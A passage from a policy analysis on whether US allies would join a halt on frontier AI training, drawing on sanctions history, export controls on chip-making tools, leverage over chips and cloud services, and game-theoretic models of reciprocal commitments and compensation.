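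ASML would lose a minority of its sales. Chinese customers accounted for 15% of its sales in the third quarter of 2022 and 9% in the fourth, according to figures in DigiTimes. The Dutch government, under American pressure, was already keeping ASML's most advanced machines out of China. The Dutch and Japanese governments also had to consider Chinese retaliation, since Beijing warned of consequences if the Netherlands blocked sales.

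Washington had a legal tool that could have reached these companies directly. American export rules normally cover goods in the United States and American goods abroad. The foreign direct product rule extends them to some goods made entirely in other countries. It applies in three steps:

1. The product must be the direct result of specified American technology or software, or come from a factory whose essential equipment is.
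2. The product itself must be of a type that the rule covers.
3. It must be going to a destination, buyer or use that the rule names.

If a product meets all three tests, the foreign company needs an American licence to sell it. A Taiwanese factory that uses American machines to make a chip for a Chinese supercomputer may therefore need one. A company that sells without one risks fines and the loss of American technology. The European Community had called a similar principle unlawful in 1982, but by 2022 almost every advanced chip factory used American software and tools.

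In October 2022 the Biden administration applied the rule to chips but not to the machines that make them, according to The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access*. It relied on persuasion for the machines and kept the rule in reserve. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, Washington restricted its own firms first because Chinese companies were buying machines as fast as they could, and because American officials wanted to show that they weren't asking allies to bear costs they wouldn't bear themselves.

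The three governments reportedly reached a deal in January 2023, but they did not publish its terms, and the restrictions came into force in stages.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | American controls on chips and chip-making tools |
| 8 March 2023 | The Dutch trade minister announces controls in a letter to parliament |
| 23 July 2023 | Japan requires licences for 23 types of tool |
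| 1 September 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for certain advanced lithography machines, but lets ASML keep shipping until the end of the year |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands extends its licensing to two older ASML models that Washington had restricted in October 2023 |
| December 2024 | The United States applies the foreign direct product rule to chip-making tools but exempts Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with comparable controls |
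| April 2025 | The Netherlands adds some measuring and inspection equipment |

Japan's controls took effect nine and a half months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls almost eleven. They also had gaps. DigiTimes, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Dutch plans might fall short of the American rules, which also covered what customers made with the machines and whether suppliers could send staff to China to maintain them. Maintenance stayed in dispute for years because machines already in China need spare parts and engineers.

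Chinese firms stocked up in the interval. TechSpot's *The Netherlands says it will join the US in restricting chipmaking-tool exports* describes warehouses filling with equipment and spare parts early in 2023. ASML's sales to China rose from €2.9bn in 2022 to €7.3bn in 2023 and €10.2bn in 2024, increasing China's share of its revenue from 14% to 36%.

Very little of that growth was backfill, since no American company makes comparable lithography machines. ASML said it was largely filling old orders for machines that make less advanced chips, which the rules still allowed. Tokyo Electron is a better test, because it competes with American toolmakers. China's share of its sales rose from about a quarter in the year to March 2023 to more than 40% in the year after. But customers in China were buying whatever they could from every supplier, and China's share of sales at its American rival Lam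 Research rose similarly, from 26% in the year to June 2023 to 42% a year later.

Some backfill did take place. In October 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers had sold China $38bn of equipment in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. It found that differences between the countries' rules had let foreign companies sell to Chinese chipmakers that American companies could not supply. But the committee had reason to stress the gaps because it wanted tighter controls, and it didn't separate backfill from stockpiling.

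The controls were still in place in 2026, and ASML expected China's share of its revenue to fall to about 20% that year. Beijing, meanwhile, was funding Chinese substitutes. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese scientists had built a prototype of the type of lithography machine ASML had never been allowed to sell in China, although the prototype had yet to produce working chips.

Allied governments cooperated on chipmaking tools, although they had not over the pipeline or Iran. Washington had stopped its own toolmakers first, and it wanted controls on only a few products from a few companies. It also let the Dutch and Japanese governments write their own rules, which they could present as national decisions. The exemption of December 2024 then gave them a reason to keep their controls, because ASML and Tokyo Electron would otherwise have needed American licences.

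### Lisa Martin's 99 cases

Three disputes could easily mislead, especially since historians remember the dramatic ones. In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Lisa Martin looked for patterns in 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945 and studied four episodes in detail, including the pipeline dispute. She took most of her data from a catalogue by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, which uses a four-point scale, from none to significant, to rate cooperation between the countries imposing sanctions.

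Martin starts from the problem of free-riding. The country that leads can offer the others rewards or threaten them over another issue, but they have to believe it will follow through. She argues that they are more likely to believe a leader that would suffer politically if it backed down, and that a leader can put itself in that position by imposing measures that hurt its own economy or by acting through an international organisation.

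The statistics fit this argument. Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, reports that sanctions costly to the leading country coincided with high levels of cooperation. According to the publisher's summary of Martin (1992), the main sources of credibility are the leader's willingness to bear heavy costs and the involvement of international institutions. In the pipeline dispute, by contrast, American firms lobbied hard for weaker sanctions, and members of Congress introduced bills to end them. Martin takes this as a sign that Congress would not have supported a trade war with the allies.

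Her estimates of how many countries will join are rough, with 95% intervals that all extend down to a single country. She also warns that the data may omit cases in which every country waited for another to lead, since those cases produced no sanctions to record. The correlation doesn't establish causation either, because shared alarm about the target may lead governments to accept heavy costs and allies to join them.

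Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, questions whether cooperation is worth what it takes to obtain. In his table of 110 cases, 61 involved no cooperation and only 10 involved significant cooperation. Earlier tests had found that sanctions with more cooperation succeeded no more often than others, and sometimes less often. But in 2009, using a larger dataset of 888 cases, Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan found that sanctions by several countries succeeded more often than sanctions by one. A sanction's success depends on its target giving in, but an AI halt needs no concession from anybody and reduces the danger as long as the participants keep to it.

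Drezner's explanation of why coalitions fail is therefore more relevant to a halt than his figures on success. He blames backsliding, in which countries join and then drop out one after another. When Carter restricted grain sales in January 1980, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised not to take advantage. A few days later the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25% above the market price, and Argentina withdrew its promise. Australia and Canada then increased their own sales, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31m tonnes that year. In Drezner's analysis, coalitions backed by an international organisation hold together better, mainly because each member is regularly reassured that the others are still taking part.

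The three disputes fit Martin's argument about costs, though not perfectly. The United States accepted losses for its own toolmakers before asking allies to do the same, and it obtained controls. In the pipeline dispute, it blocked General Electric's sales but protected its farmers. It sold little to Iran, although Boeing lost orders with a list price of nearly $20bn. The disputes provide less evidence about institutions. No international organisation backed the American position in any of them, and the Dutch and Japanese joined anyway.

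### Why governments refused and firms complied

A government that defies Washington usually suffers little itself, because the American penalties fall on companies. It can also gain support at home by standing up for national sovereignty, but that support doesn't replace a company's lost American customers. France defied the United States over both the pipeline and Iran. French firms still delivered for the pipeline in 1982, but Total left Iran in 2018.

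The size of the firms' American business explains part of the difference. Losing the pipeline contract could have bankrupted AEG-Kanis, whereas losing South Pars mattered far less to Total than losing American banks would have. The American penalties in 1982 were also milder. Washington soon narrowed its orders against the European firms to cover only oil and gas equipment and technology. The penalties still hurt, and after Reagan lifted them, Margaret Thatcher said British firms had been incurring "heavy penalties" (Hansard (1982)).

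The home government's demands also mattered. Britain and France ordered companies to deliver particular machines under signed contracts, so compliance was easy to check. An order from home also gave a subsidiary such as Dresser's an excuse to offer its parent company and Washington. The EU could only forbid companies to leave Iran in order to comply with US sanctions, and it couldn't make them invest there.

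The companies that sell chip-making tools had no such conflict, because their own governments' licensing rules mostly agreed with the American rules. They obeyed, but they sold whatever was still legal until the law changed. A government that wants to slow its firms down therefore has to write the restriction precisely and bring it into force quickly.

### How an AI halt would differ

In all three disputes, the United States asked allied companies to give up customers in a rival country. Under a halt order, they would have to stop developing their own technology. Total could leave Iran and remain an oil company, but a laboratory that stops training models has given up its main work. The business it would put at risk at home would be far larger than the €10m of profit in Iran in the earlier example, so the same American threat might not be enough. The laboratory's dependence on American chips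 and cloud services would then matter more than its American sales.

The pipeline dispute is the best guide to how an ally might react if it sees the American demand as one-sided. Washington would weaken its case if it halted training but let its own companies keep selling existing models abroad, since allies would probably view those sales as they viewed American grain sales to the Soviet Union. However, the pipeline ban tried to stop deliveries under existing contracts, whereas a halt applies mainly to future work. A government can make a company ship finished turbines, but it can't make a laboratory produce a better model if the engineers have left or the computers have stopped.

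The Iran case suggests that a halting state could stop some allied developers even if their governments refused to mirror the order. Total announced its likely departure within eight days, much faster than any allied government is likely to pass a law. An ally could try to prevent this with a blocking statute, but the EU's covers only the laws on its list. The EU took two months from the Commission's decision to add the Iran sanctions, and companies left anyway. A halt order backed by threats might persuade large companies with many American customers and investors, but have much less effect on a small developer that sells mostly at home.

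The dispute over chip-tool controls is the closest to a request to mirror a halt, since the Netherlands and Japan wrote matching rules, but they were slow to do so. If an ally took as long as Japan to mirror a six-month halt, its order would take effect three and a half months after the halt had ended. The Dutch timetable would add more than another month. Allies would also have the same reason to hurry before the rules took effect that Chinese chipmakers had in 2023, and a developer that expected a halt could start its largest training run early.

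A halt would also be harder to enforce than the export controls. ASML ships each of its most advanced machines in dozens of crates and knows where each machine goes. A training run is harder to spot because it takes place inside a data centre that may be doing other work at the same time. The export controls also depended on very few companies, and every month they kept machines out of China had some effect. If the danger from AI depends on the least careful developer, a halt with gaps as wide as those in the 2023 controls would leave most of that danger in place.

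## Leverage over chips, cloud services and model access

If the halting state can't persuade an ally to mirror its order, it can threaten to withhold something the ally needs. In the mirroring condition, this leverage counts towards R. The United States has a lot to withhold. Its companies design most of the world's AI chips, own the largest cloud services (which rent out computing power over the internet) and train the best models, and its armed forces help defend most of its allies.

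These levers work at different speeds. Chips that an ally already has keep working after deliveries stop, so a chip ban can't interrupt a training run, though it can delay the next one. A cloud company can lock a customer out the same day.

| What Washington withholds | Effect on a run already under way | Effect on the next run | Main cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Very little | Smaller or later | Lost chip sales |
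| Chip design software | None | None for two or three years | Lost software sales |
| Cloud services | Stops it within days if American companies run the machines | The laboratory must find other machines | Distrust among all foreign cloud customers |
| Frontier models | Slower engineering work | Slower engineering work | Lost subscriptions, some of them to the ally's own firms |
| Security guarantees | None, unless the government gives in | None, unless the government gives in | Weaker alliances |

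### Chips and chip design software

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips supplied more than 60% of the world's AI computing power and that Google's and Amazon's chips supplied much of the rest. No ally makes a rival chip in comparable numbers. TSMC manufactures most of these chips in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule lets Washington control where they go.

Nvidia says that its chips have no kill switch, so Washington probably couldn't turn off the ones already delivered. Those chips wouldn't wear out quickly either. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 Nvidia chips, it recorded 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost less than 5% of its chips in six months at that rate. Future training runs are more vulnerable because they may depend on chips that haven't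 been delivered. A laboratory that planned to use 40,000 chips but received only 10,000 would need about four times as long for the same training.

A rule that the US Commerce Department issued in November 2026 shows how American law could also reach chips that are already installed. It targets Chinese companies that rent American chips in third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre may need American authorisation for chips it already has if it starts using them to serve such companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that operators already above it have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

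Washington could write a similar rule against companies that train models during a halt. At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, so the same limit would catch practically any frontier training run. But the main penalty would still be the loss of future chips, which a laboratory might accept to finish its current model. A 90-day grace period would also use up half of a six-month halt.

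The November rule is not aimed at allies. Data centres in allied countries can still buy American chips, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But the rule requires licences for chips going to some friendly countries, including Singapore and Brazil. It also disrupts the work of Israeli chip designers that lack prior American approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

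American policy on allies has also changed repeatedly. President Biden's last chip rule, of January 2025, placed almost no restrictions on a small group of close allies, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Trump administration never enforced that rule. In March 2026 it was drafting a system in which even allies would need advance approval for large purchases, according to The Daily Perspective's *US Forges Stricter AI Export Controls, Rejects Biden's Complex Framework* (2026). An ally might reasonably doubt that mirroring a halt would secure its chip supply for long.

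Cutting off access to chip design software would work much more slowly. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German company Siemens sell roughly three-quarters of it. In May 2025 the US government told all three to stop selling to China without a licence, then lifted the restriction in early July as part of a deal in which China eased its limits on rare-earth exports. A new chip takes two or three years to get from design to data centre, so a software ban would be almost irrelevant to a six-month halt.

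### Cloud services

Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market in 2025, and European companies had about 15%, according to the market-research firm Synergy Research Group. Most of that market is ordinary business computing, so the figures are a better guide to how much a general cut-off would hurt an ally's economy than to whether it would stop the ally's AI laboratories.

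Washington's leverage over a foreign laboratory depends on whose machines the laboratory uses. In 2025 Mistral announced its own data centre south of Paris, with 18,000 Nvidia chips, and Washington would find it hard to interrupt a training run there. Cohere planned to use a data centre in Ontario operated by CoreWeave, an American company. Washington could stop a run there without threatening Canada, by writing the halt order to bar American companies from hosting covered training for anyone.

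Cloud companies can cut off customers quickly. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. An American company had cut off an Indian customer after European sanctions, so any government with leverage over a cloud company can evidently cause this kind of disruption.

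Cutting off one laboratory would cost American cloud companies little in direct sales. But banks and hospitals across Europe would wonder whether they might be next, and some would switch to other providers. Cutting off a whole country would do so much damage that an ally might not believe the threat.

### Frontier models and the American licensing arrangement

Washington has most recently used access to models as leverage. In June, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its directive on Fable and Mythos, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026).

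Since then, Washington has also gained influence over which models companies release, and to whom. The process starts with the executive order of June 2026, which Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) sets out:

1. The National Security Agency assesses a model's cyber capabilities, using classified tests, and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for 30 days.
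3. The developer can then release it to "trusted partners", whom it chooses together with the government.

The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long these partners may have exclusive access to the model. It calls the process voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement, but companies have treated the government's approval as necessary. OpenAI, for example, waited for approval, which Axios reported on 8 July, before launching GPT-5.6 broadly. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the June directive was an implicit threat to every other developer. The think tank is a critic of the administration, and Conner wrote the article, so it doesn't independently support his similar argument in October.

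Whether American companies may share unreleased models with allied governments is still unclear. In September the administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). It said it wanted to make sure the models were secure. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that the administration had restored the institute's access by 11 October, after lobbying by the British AI minister. Two days later Conner still listed model sharing with foreign governments as an open question. Britain therefore seems to have won an exception, and other allies have no published rule to rely on.

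Nobody has reported that Washington wanted anything from Britain in return for access. If it withheld such access to press an ally for a halt, it would deprive that ally of the evidence most likely to convince it.

Losing American models wouldn't stop an allied laboratory's training run, although its engineers would lose coding tools they may depend on. The ally's other businesses would suffer more, but some would switch to domestic AI companies, which would offset part of the ally's loss. If the halt had already switched off the best models everywhere, Washington could no longer use access to them as leverage.

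Using this leverage is also expensive for the United States. Anthropic says that 80% of its consumer use is overseas, according to The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers*. The leverage doesn't work on open-weight models, because developers lose control of them once they publish the weights (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The White House left open models out of its AI framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

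### Security guarantees

The United States has used its role as a protector to stop an ally's technology programme before. In 1975 South Korea was planning to buy a French plant that could have extracted plutonium for nuclear weapons. American diplomats warned that the purchase would put the whole partnership at risk, and South Korea dropped the plan in January 1976. South Korea depended on American troops to deter North Korea, so the partnership mattered far more to it than the plant.

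Withholding support can change a government's position quickly. In early March 2025 the United States stopped sending Ukraine weapons and intelligence, and resumed about a week later, when Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. However, Ukraine was at war and had no formal alliance to rely on.

France has its own nuclear weapons, so it would be much harder to frighten. An American threat to leave NATO over a training run would also be hard to believe, partly because a 2023 law bars the president from withdrawing without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. Smaller steps, such as sharing less intelligence, are more plausible, but they would weaken the United States as well as the ally against Russia and China. An ally that lost faith in American protection might also want its own nuclear weapons.

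### What allies hold in return

Several allies control supplies that American AI companies need, including the lithography machines that ASML makes in the Netherlands. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung made about four-fifths of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips in 2025, and the American company Micron made most of the rest. Japanese companies make around nine-tenths of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chip factories use to print circuits.

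Cutting off memory supplies would work fastest, because every finished AI chip needs memory. A ban on new lithography machines would take a year or more to reduce the supply of chips, although chipmakers would notice sooner if ASML stopped servicing the machines they already have.

Using any of these levers would be risky because these allies themselves depend on the United States. ASML's most advanced machines use a light source made in San Diego, and South Korea still relies on American troops for its defense. The ally with the most to lose from a halt may not be the one with leverage. France has the AI developer Mistral but no chip-equipment maker comparable to ASML, although ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder in 2025. An embargo on memory chips would also slow AI development in general, so a state that ordered a halt because it sincerely feared AI might not mind it much.

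The EU as a whole can restrict access to its market. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023, applies when a foreign country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. A threat to withhold chips unless France halts Mistral would fit that definition closely. The EU could respond with tariffs, or limit American companies' sales of services and access to public contracts.

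The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument is slow to use. The European Commission has about four months to examine a case, and member states then have eight to ten weeks to decide, by a qualified majority, whether it amounts to coercion. The EU must also try to negotiate before it retaliates. A six-month halt would probably end before the EU could act. The EU had never used the instrument when Emmanuel Macron called for it in January 2026, in response to Trump's threat of tariffs over Greenland. Trump withdrew the threat within days. The possibility of retaliation may have contributed, but markets had also fallen and other leaders had objected.

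### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published the best-known theory of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They observe that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by connecting where everyone else already is. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and institutions that can use that authority.

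Farrell and Newman distinguish the chokepoint effect, in which a state cuts others off from a network's hub, from the panopticon effect, in which it watches what passes through. They illustrate both with SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. The United States obtained SWIFT's data after the attacks of September 2001 to trace terrorists' money, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

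The panopticon effect may be the more useful of the two for a halt. Under the November chip rule, suppliers should keep records of who owns a data centre's customers, and a data centre's refusal to provide this information is a red flag. Similar records could show Washington which companies were renting enough chips to train a frontier model.

The theory also predicts that using a chokepoint encourages others to build substitutes. Britain's nuclear programme is an early example. The United States ended its nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and full cooperation resumed in 1958.

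A dispute between two American allies shows that some restricted goods can be replaced much faster than others. In July 2019 Japan tightened exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays. South Korea found other sources of hydrogen fluoride, and its imports of that chemical from Japan fell by almost nine-tenths between 2018 and 2022. Photoresist is harder to make, and about three-quarters of South Korea's photoresist imports still came from Japan in 2022.

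American leverage over models should erode faster than leverage over chips, because models are easier to replace. Chinese laboratories are already the global default for open-weight models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that Biden's chip rule could push countries with restricted access towards open-source AI, with China as the main contributor. After the June directive, A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere described governments' attitude to American AI: "We'll build around what we can't" (Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026)). Replacing Nvidia, ASML and TSMC together would take much longer. If the danger is near, Washington may decide that a chip threat is worth using even though it will be weaker next time.

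### How much pressure would be enough

In the baseline example, mirroring the order brings the ally €10bn in benefits and costs it €20bn, so a threat will change its decision only if the expected loss from refusing exceeds €10bn. If the ally sees a 50% chance that Washington will carry out the threat, the penalty has to exceed €20bn.

The threat can also change what the ally believes. In the signalling example, an ally that saw American laboratories exempted from the halt put p at 0.44%. If a threat over chips makes the baseline ally equally suspicious, its p falls from 2% to 0.44%. The benefit of mirroring is then 0.0044 × 0.05 × €10,000bn = €2.2bn, and the threat has to be worth more than €20bn − €2.2bn = €17.8bn. A €15bn threat would therefore fail, although it would have worked with p at 2%.

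The table gives the penalty needed, depending on how suspicious the ally becomes and how likely it thinks Washington is to act.

| Ally's p after the threat | Certain to act | 50% likely | 25% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no new suspicion) | €10bn | €20bn | €40bn |
| 1.3% (some suspicion) | €13.5bn | €27bn | €54bn |
| 0.44% (strong suspicion) | €17.8bn | €35.6bn | €71.2bn |

A chip ban may not cost the ally this much. Suppose the ally planned to buy €8bn of American-designed chips a year and expected a net gain of €0.50 on each euro spent. A ban would then cost it €4bn a year, and would have to last two and a half years to reach €10bn, or almost four and a half to reach €17.8bn. The ally would have to believe that Washington would maintain the ban, and forgo Nvidia's sales, long after a six-month halt had ended.

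A general cloud cut-off would cost the ally €10bn much sooner. If the ally's economy produces €1,000bn a year and the cut-off stops a tenth of that, the ally loses about €0.27bn a day, or €10bn in just over five weeks. But a cut-off would also hurt American companies in the ally's market and might lead the EU to retaliate, so the ally might put the chance of one at well under 25%.

Washington could instead stop the ally's laboratories from training by cutting off their cloud services. If the laboratories couldn't train anywhere else, the gain to the ally's firms would fall from €15bn to the €6bn they earn from customers who switch. But a matching order would then not reduce the danger any further, so the ally would have no reason to spend €5bn on issuing one. Washington would have to keep the cut-off in place itself, and the ally's government would remain free to help its laboratories find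 other machines.

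## Reciprocal commitments and compensation

Unlike a cut-off, a reciprocal promise gives an ally's government its own reason to want the halt to last. Each country halts only as long as the others do, so an ally that cheats risks losing the safety that the other countries' halts provide.

### Repeated halts and the threat to resume

The earlier example had five identical allies and used the sum rule, under which risk falls in proportion to the compute that stops. In a single six-month halt, an ally gained €30bn if all five halted but €40bn if it carried on while the other four halted, so all five refused. If the halt instead comes up for renewal every six months, and the other four will resume for good once they catch the fifth cheating, the cheat gains an extra €10bn in the first round but gives up €30bn in each later one.

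How much the later rounds matter depends on δ (delta), the weight the ally gives to the next round compared with the present one. A government that expects to lose the next election, or thinks the agreement will soon collapse anyway, has a low δ. Complying is worth 30 + 30δ + 30δ² + …, or 30 ÷ (1 − δ), while cheating is worth 40 once. The ally therefore complies if δ is above 0.25. A temporary punishment can also work. If the others resume for only one round and then halt again, a δ above one third is enough.

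Most governments could meet that condition, but it applies only if the others notice the cheating by the next renewal. If they take T rounds to notice, an ally can collect €40bn in each of those rounds by cheating, so it complies only if δ^T is above 0.25.

| Time before the others respond | δ above which the ally complies |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.25 |
| 1 year | 0.50 |
| 2 years | 0.71 |
| 4 years | 0.84 |

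The threat also weakens if one round of cheating could be decisive. With δ at 0.9, complying is worth €300bn. Suppose a round of secret training might win a lead worth €1,000bn that no rival could ever close. Cheating is then the better choice if the chance of winning that lead is above 26%. A mid-sized ally whose laboratory is eight months behind won't rate its own chance that high, but it may well fear that the United States or China does. If the secret training causes the catastrophe, there is also no later round in which to punish anyone.

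A state that halts AI development because it fears AI has trouble making a threat to resume believable, since resuming would recreate the danger it wanted to avoid. A limited threat, such as restarting one class of training for a month, is more plausible.

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 is a useful precedent because one American ally refused to join it. In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing, without a treaty, while they negotiated a ban. France, which had not yet built a bomb, went ahead and tested its first in Algeria in February 1960. The other three kept to their halt until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing after preparing in secret. It carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year and mentioned the French tests among its reasons for resuming.

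After the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, the United States was testing underground again within two weeks, but it didn't start a full series of atmospheric tests until April 1962. The Soviet Union had prepared in advance, so it gained several months even though other countries could easily detect its explosions. An AI developer that kept its data, staff and chips ready during a halt would have the same advantage, and nobody would detect it resuming work.

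### Halting only if enough others join

Under a minimum-participation clause, no country has to halt until enough have signed, so a small contributor's signature can be decisive. In the baseline example, the ally's own halt removes 5% of the risk. If its signature completes the group and triggers halts elsewhere that remove another 25%, d rises to 30%. The benefit is then 0.02 × 0.30 × €10,000bn = €60bn, against a cost of €20bn. The lowest p that justifies signing falls from 4% to about 0.7%, so even a fairly sceptical government might agree.

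However, the ally may doubt that it is the deciding member. If enough countries join without it, its signature adds only the usual 5%, and joining leaves it €10bn worse off than staying out. If too few join, the halt never takes effect, and the ally loses only the roughly €2bn it spent getting the order through cabinet and parliament.

| Chance that it decides | Chance that enough join without it | Chance that too few join | Expected gain from signing |
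|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | €40bn |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | €17bn |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | €1.6bn |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | −€4.2bn |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | €1.4bn |

The ally has the same small chance of being decisive in the last two rows, but it signs only in the one where it expects the agreement to fail. The clause protects the ally from halting alone, which is what countries fear in an assurance game, but it doesn't stop countries from leaving the halting to others.

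Negotiators could set the threshold for an agreement to take effect so high that it needs every member, but each member could then demand concessions in return for joining. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases required ratification by industrialised countries that accounted for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States rejected it in 2001, it couldn't take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in late 2004, a few months after agreeing terms with the European Union for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. A high threshold can also keep an agreement from taking effect at all. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named countries, and it still isn't in force three decades later because several of them, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it.

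A minimum-participation clause also conflicts with the leader's best way to show good faith, which is to stop first. As a compromise, the United States could halt at once for 60 days and extend the halt only if enough allies had joined by then. But an ally that thought Washington was truly frightened would expect it to extend the halt anyway, so that ally would put d back at 5% and refuse to join.

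### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, combined a participation threshold with penalties and money. It could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals. Enough countries ratified it for it to take effect in January 1989. Members had to stop importing these chemicals from non-members, then stop exporting to them, and later stop buying some products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Non-members could avoid these restrictions by showing that they were following the protocol's rules. South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992, and accounts of the protocol usually give the trade rules much of the credit.

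Poorer countries objected that the Montreal Protocol would make them pay for a problem rich countries had caused. They received ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 a fund financed by rich countries covered the additional cost of switching from ozone-depleting chemicals. The fund's first three-year budget was $160m, with another $80m if China and India joined the protocol, which both had done by the end of 1992. The fund has since approved projects worth more than $4bn. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

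Barrett's work suggests that some of this success was easy. But the trade rules and the fund still matter as evidence about the reluctant countries, which had less to gain.

The Montreal Protocol differs from an AI halt in at least two ways. Chemical companies such as DuPont could sell substitutes for the chemicals they gave up, whereas an AI laboratory barred from training has no other frontier product to sell. A country that joined the protocol late did a little extra damage to the ozone layer, but if the danger from AI depends on the least careful developer, a country that joined a halt late could do all the damage.

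Cheating on the Montreal Protocol was also easier to detect than cheating on an AI halt would be. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for about five years, although no country admitted to producing it. Air samples later pointed to eastern China, and emissions fell. Air sampling can't detect a training run, and detecting one five years late would be useless.

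### Nordhaus's climate clubs

The economist William Nordhaus's model in *Climate Clubs* (2015) relies on penalties for outsiders. It divides the world into 15 regions, each of which decides whether to join a club. Members charge at least a target price for carbon dioxide emissions and put the same tariff on everything they import from non-members. Nordhaus tried tariffs of up to 10%.

| Target price per tonne of CO₂ | What tariffs achieved |
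|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | Every region joined, at tariffs of a few per cent |
| $50 | At 5% or more, the club secured over 90% of the gains from full cooperation |
| $100 | Even 10% didn't hold a large club together |

Without a tariff, the only stable clubs did almost nothing to cut emissions. Tariffs worked partly because, in the model, they slightly benefit the countries that impose them, so members have no reason to drop them. They failed at a carbon price of $100 because doubling the carbon price roughly quadruples the cost of complying, while a given tariff hurts outsiders no more than before.

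A halt resembles the $100 case. It would cost the invented ally €20bn in six months, or 4% of its output over that time if its economy produces €1,000bn a year. Suppose it exports €80bn of goods a year to the United States. A 5% American tariff would cost its exporters at most €2bn over the six months. Closing the €10bn gap between the cost and the benefit of mirroring would take a tariff of about 25%. Other EU countries couldn't add to the pressure on a fellow member, because they can't charge tariffs on one another's goods.

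Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, but the European Union very likely would. Governments have been wary of penalty tariffs even for climate policy, and the climate club that the G7 countries launched in 2022 has none.

A club for AI could deny outsiders something they value more than low tariffs, such as chips. But it might not achieve most of its aim if it leaves out one capable laboratory, whereas a climate club can do so with nine-tenths of the world's emissions.

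### Paying an ally to stop

The halting state could instead pay its ally to mirror the order. Suppose the United States agrees with the baseline ally that p is 2% and d is 5%, but values its loss from a catastrophe at €100,000bn, ten times the ally's figure. The ally's halt is then worth 0.02 × 0.05 × €100,000bn = €100bn to the United States. The ally would agree for a little over €10bn, so both could gain from a deal.

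In 1971 the United States promised Turkey, a NATO ally, about $35m in compensation for banning the growing of opium poppies, then a major source of heroin in American cities. Turkish farmers thought the money far too little, and the ban was unpopular. A newly elected government lifted it in 1974, after about two years of compliance. Turkey then adopted a harvesting method that made it much harder to divert opium to smugglers, and it has grown poppies for medicine ever since. An elected government could abandon a paid AI halt in the same way, particularly if the money went to the treasury while the companies bore the losses.

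Payment can also encourage the activity it is meant to stop. A scheme under the Kyoto Protocol gave factories carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making refrigerants. The credits were worth so much that some factories appear to have made more refrigerant to have more HFC-23 to destroy. If Washington compensated only countries with frontier laboratories, Germany would have a stronger financial reason to go ahead with its plan for three such laboratories.

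Money is the right offer only for an ally that refuses because of what its firms would lose. Other offers fit other reasons.

| Offer | Reason for refusal it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared access to the halted models | Fear of dependence, and doubt about the danger | Someone may steal or misuse the model, and Washington can end the access |
| Guaranteed revenue or compute | What the ally's firms would gain by carrying on (G) | Firms will exaggerate their losses |
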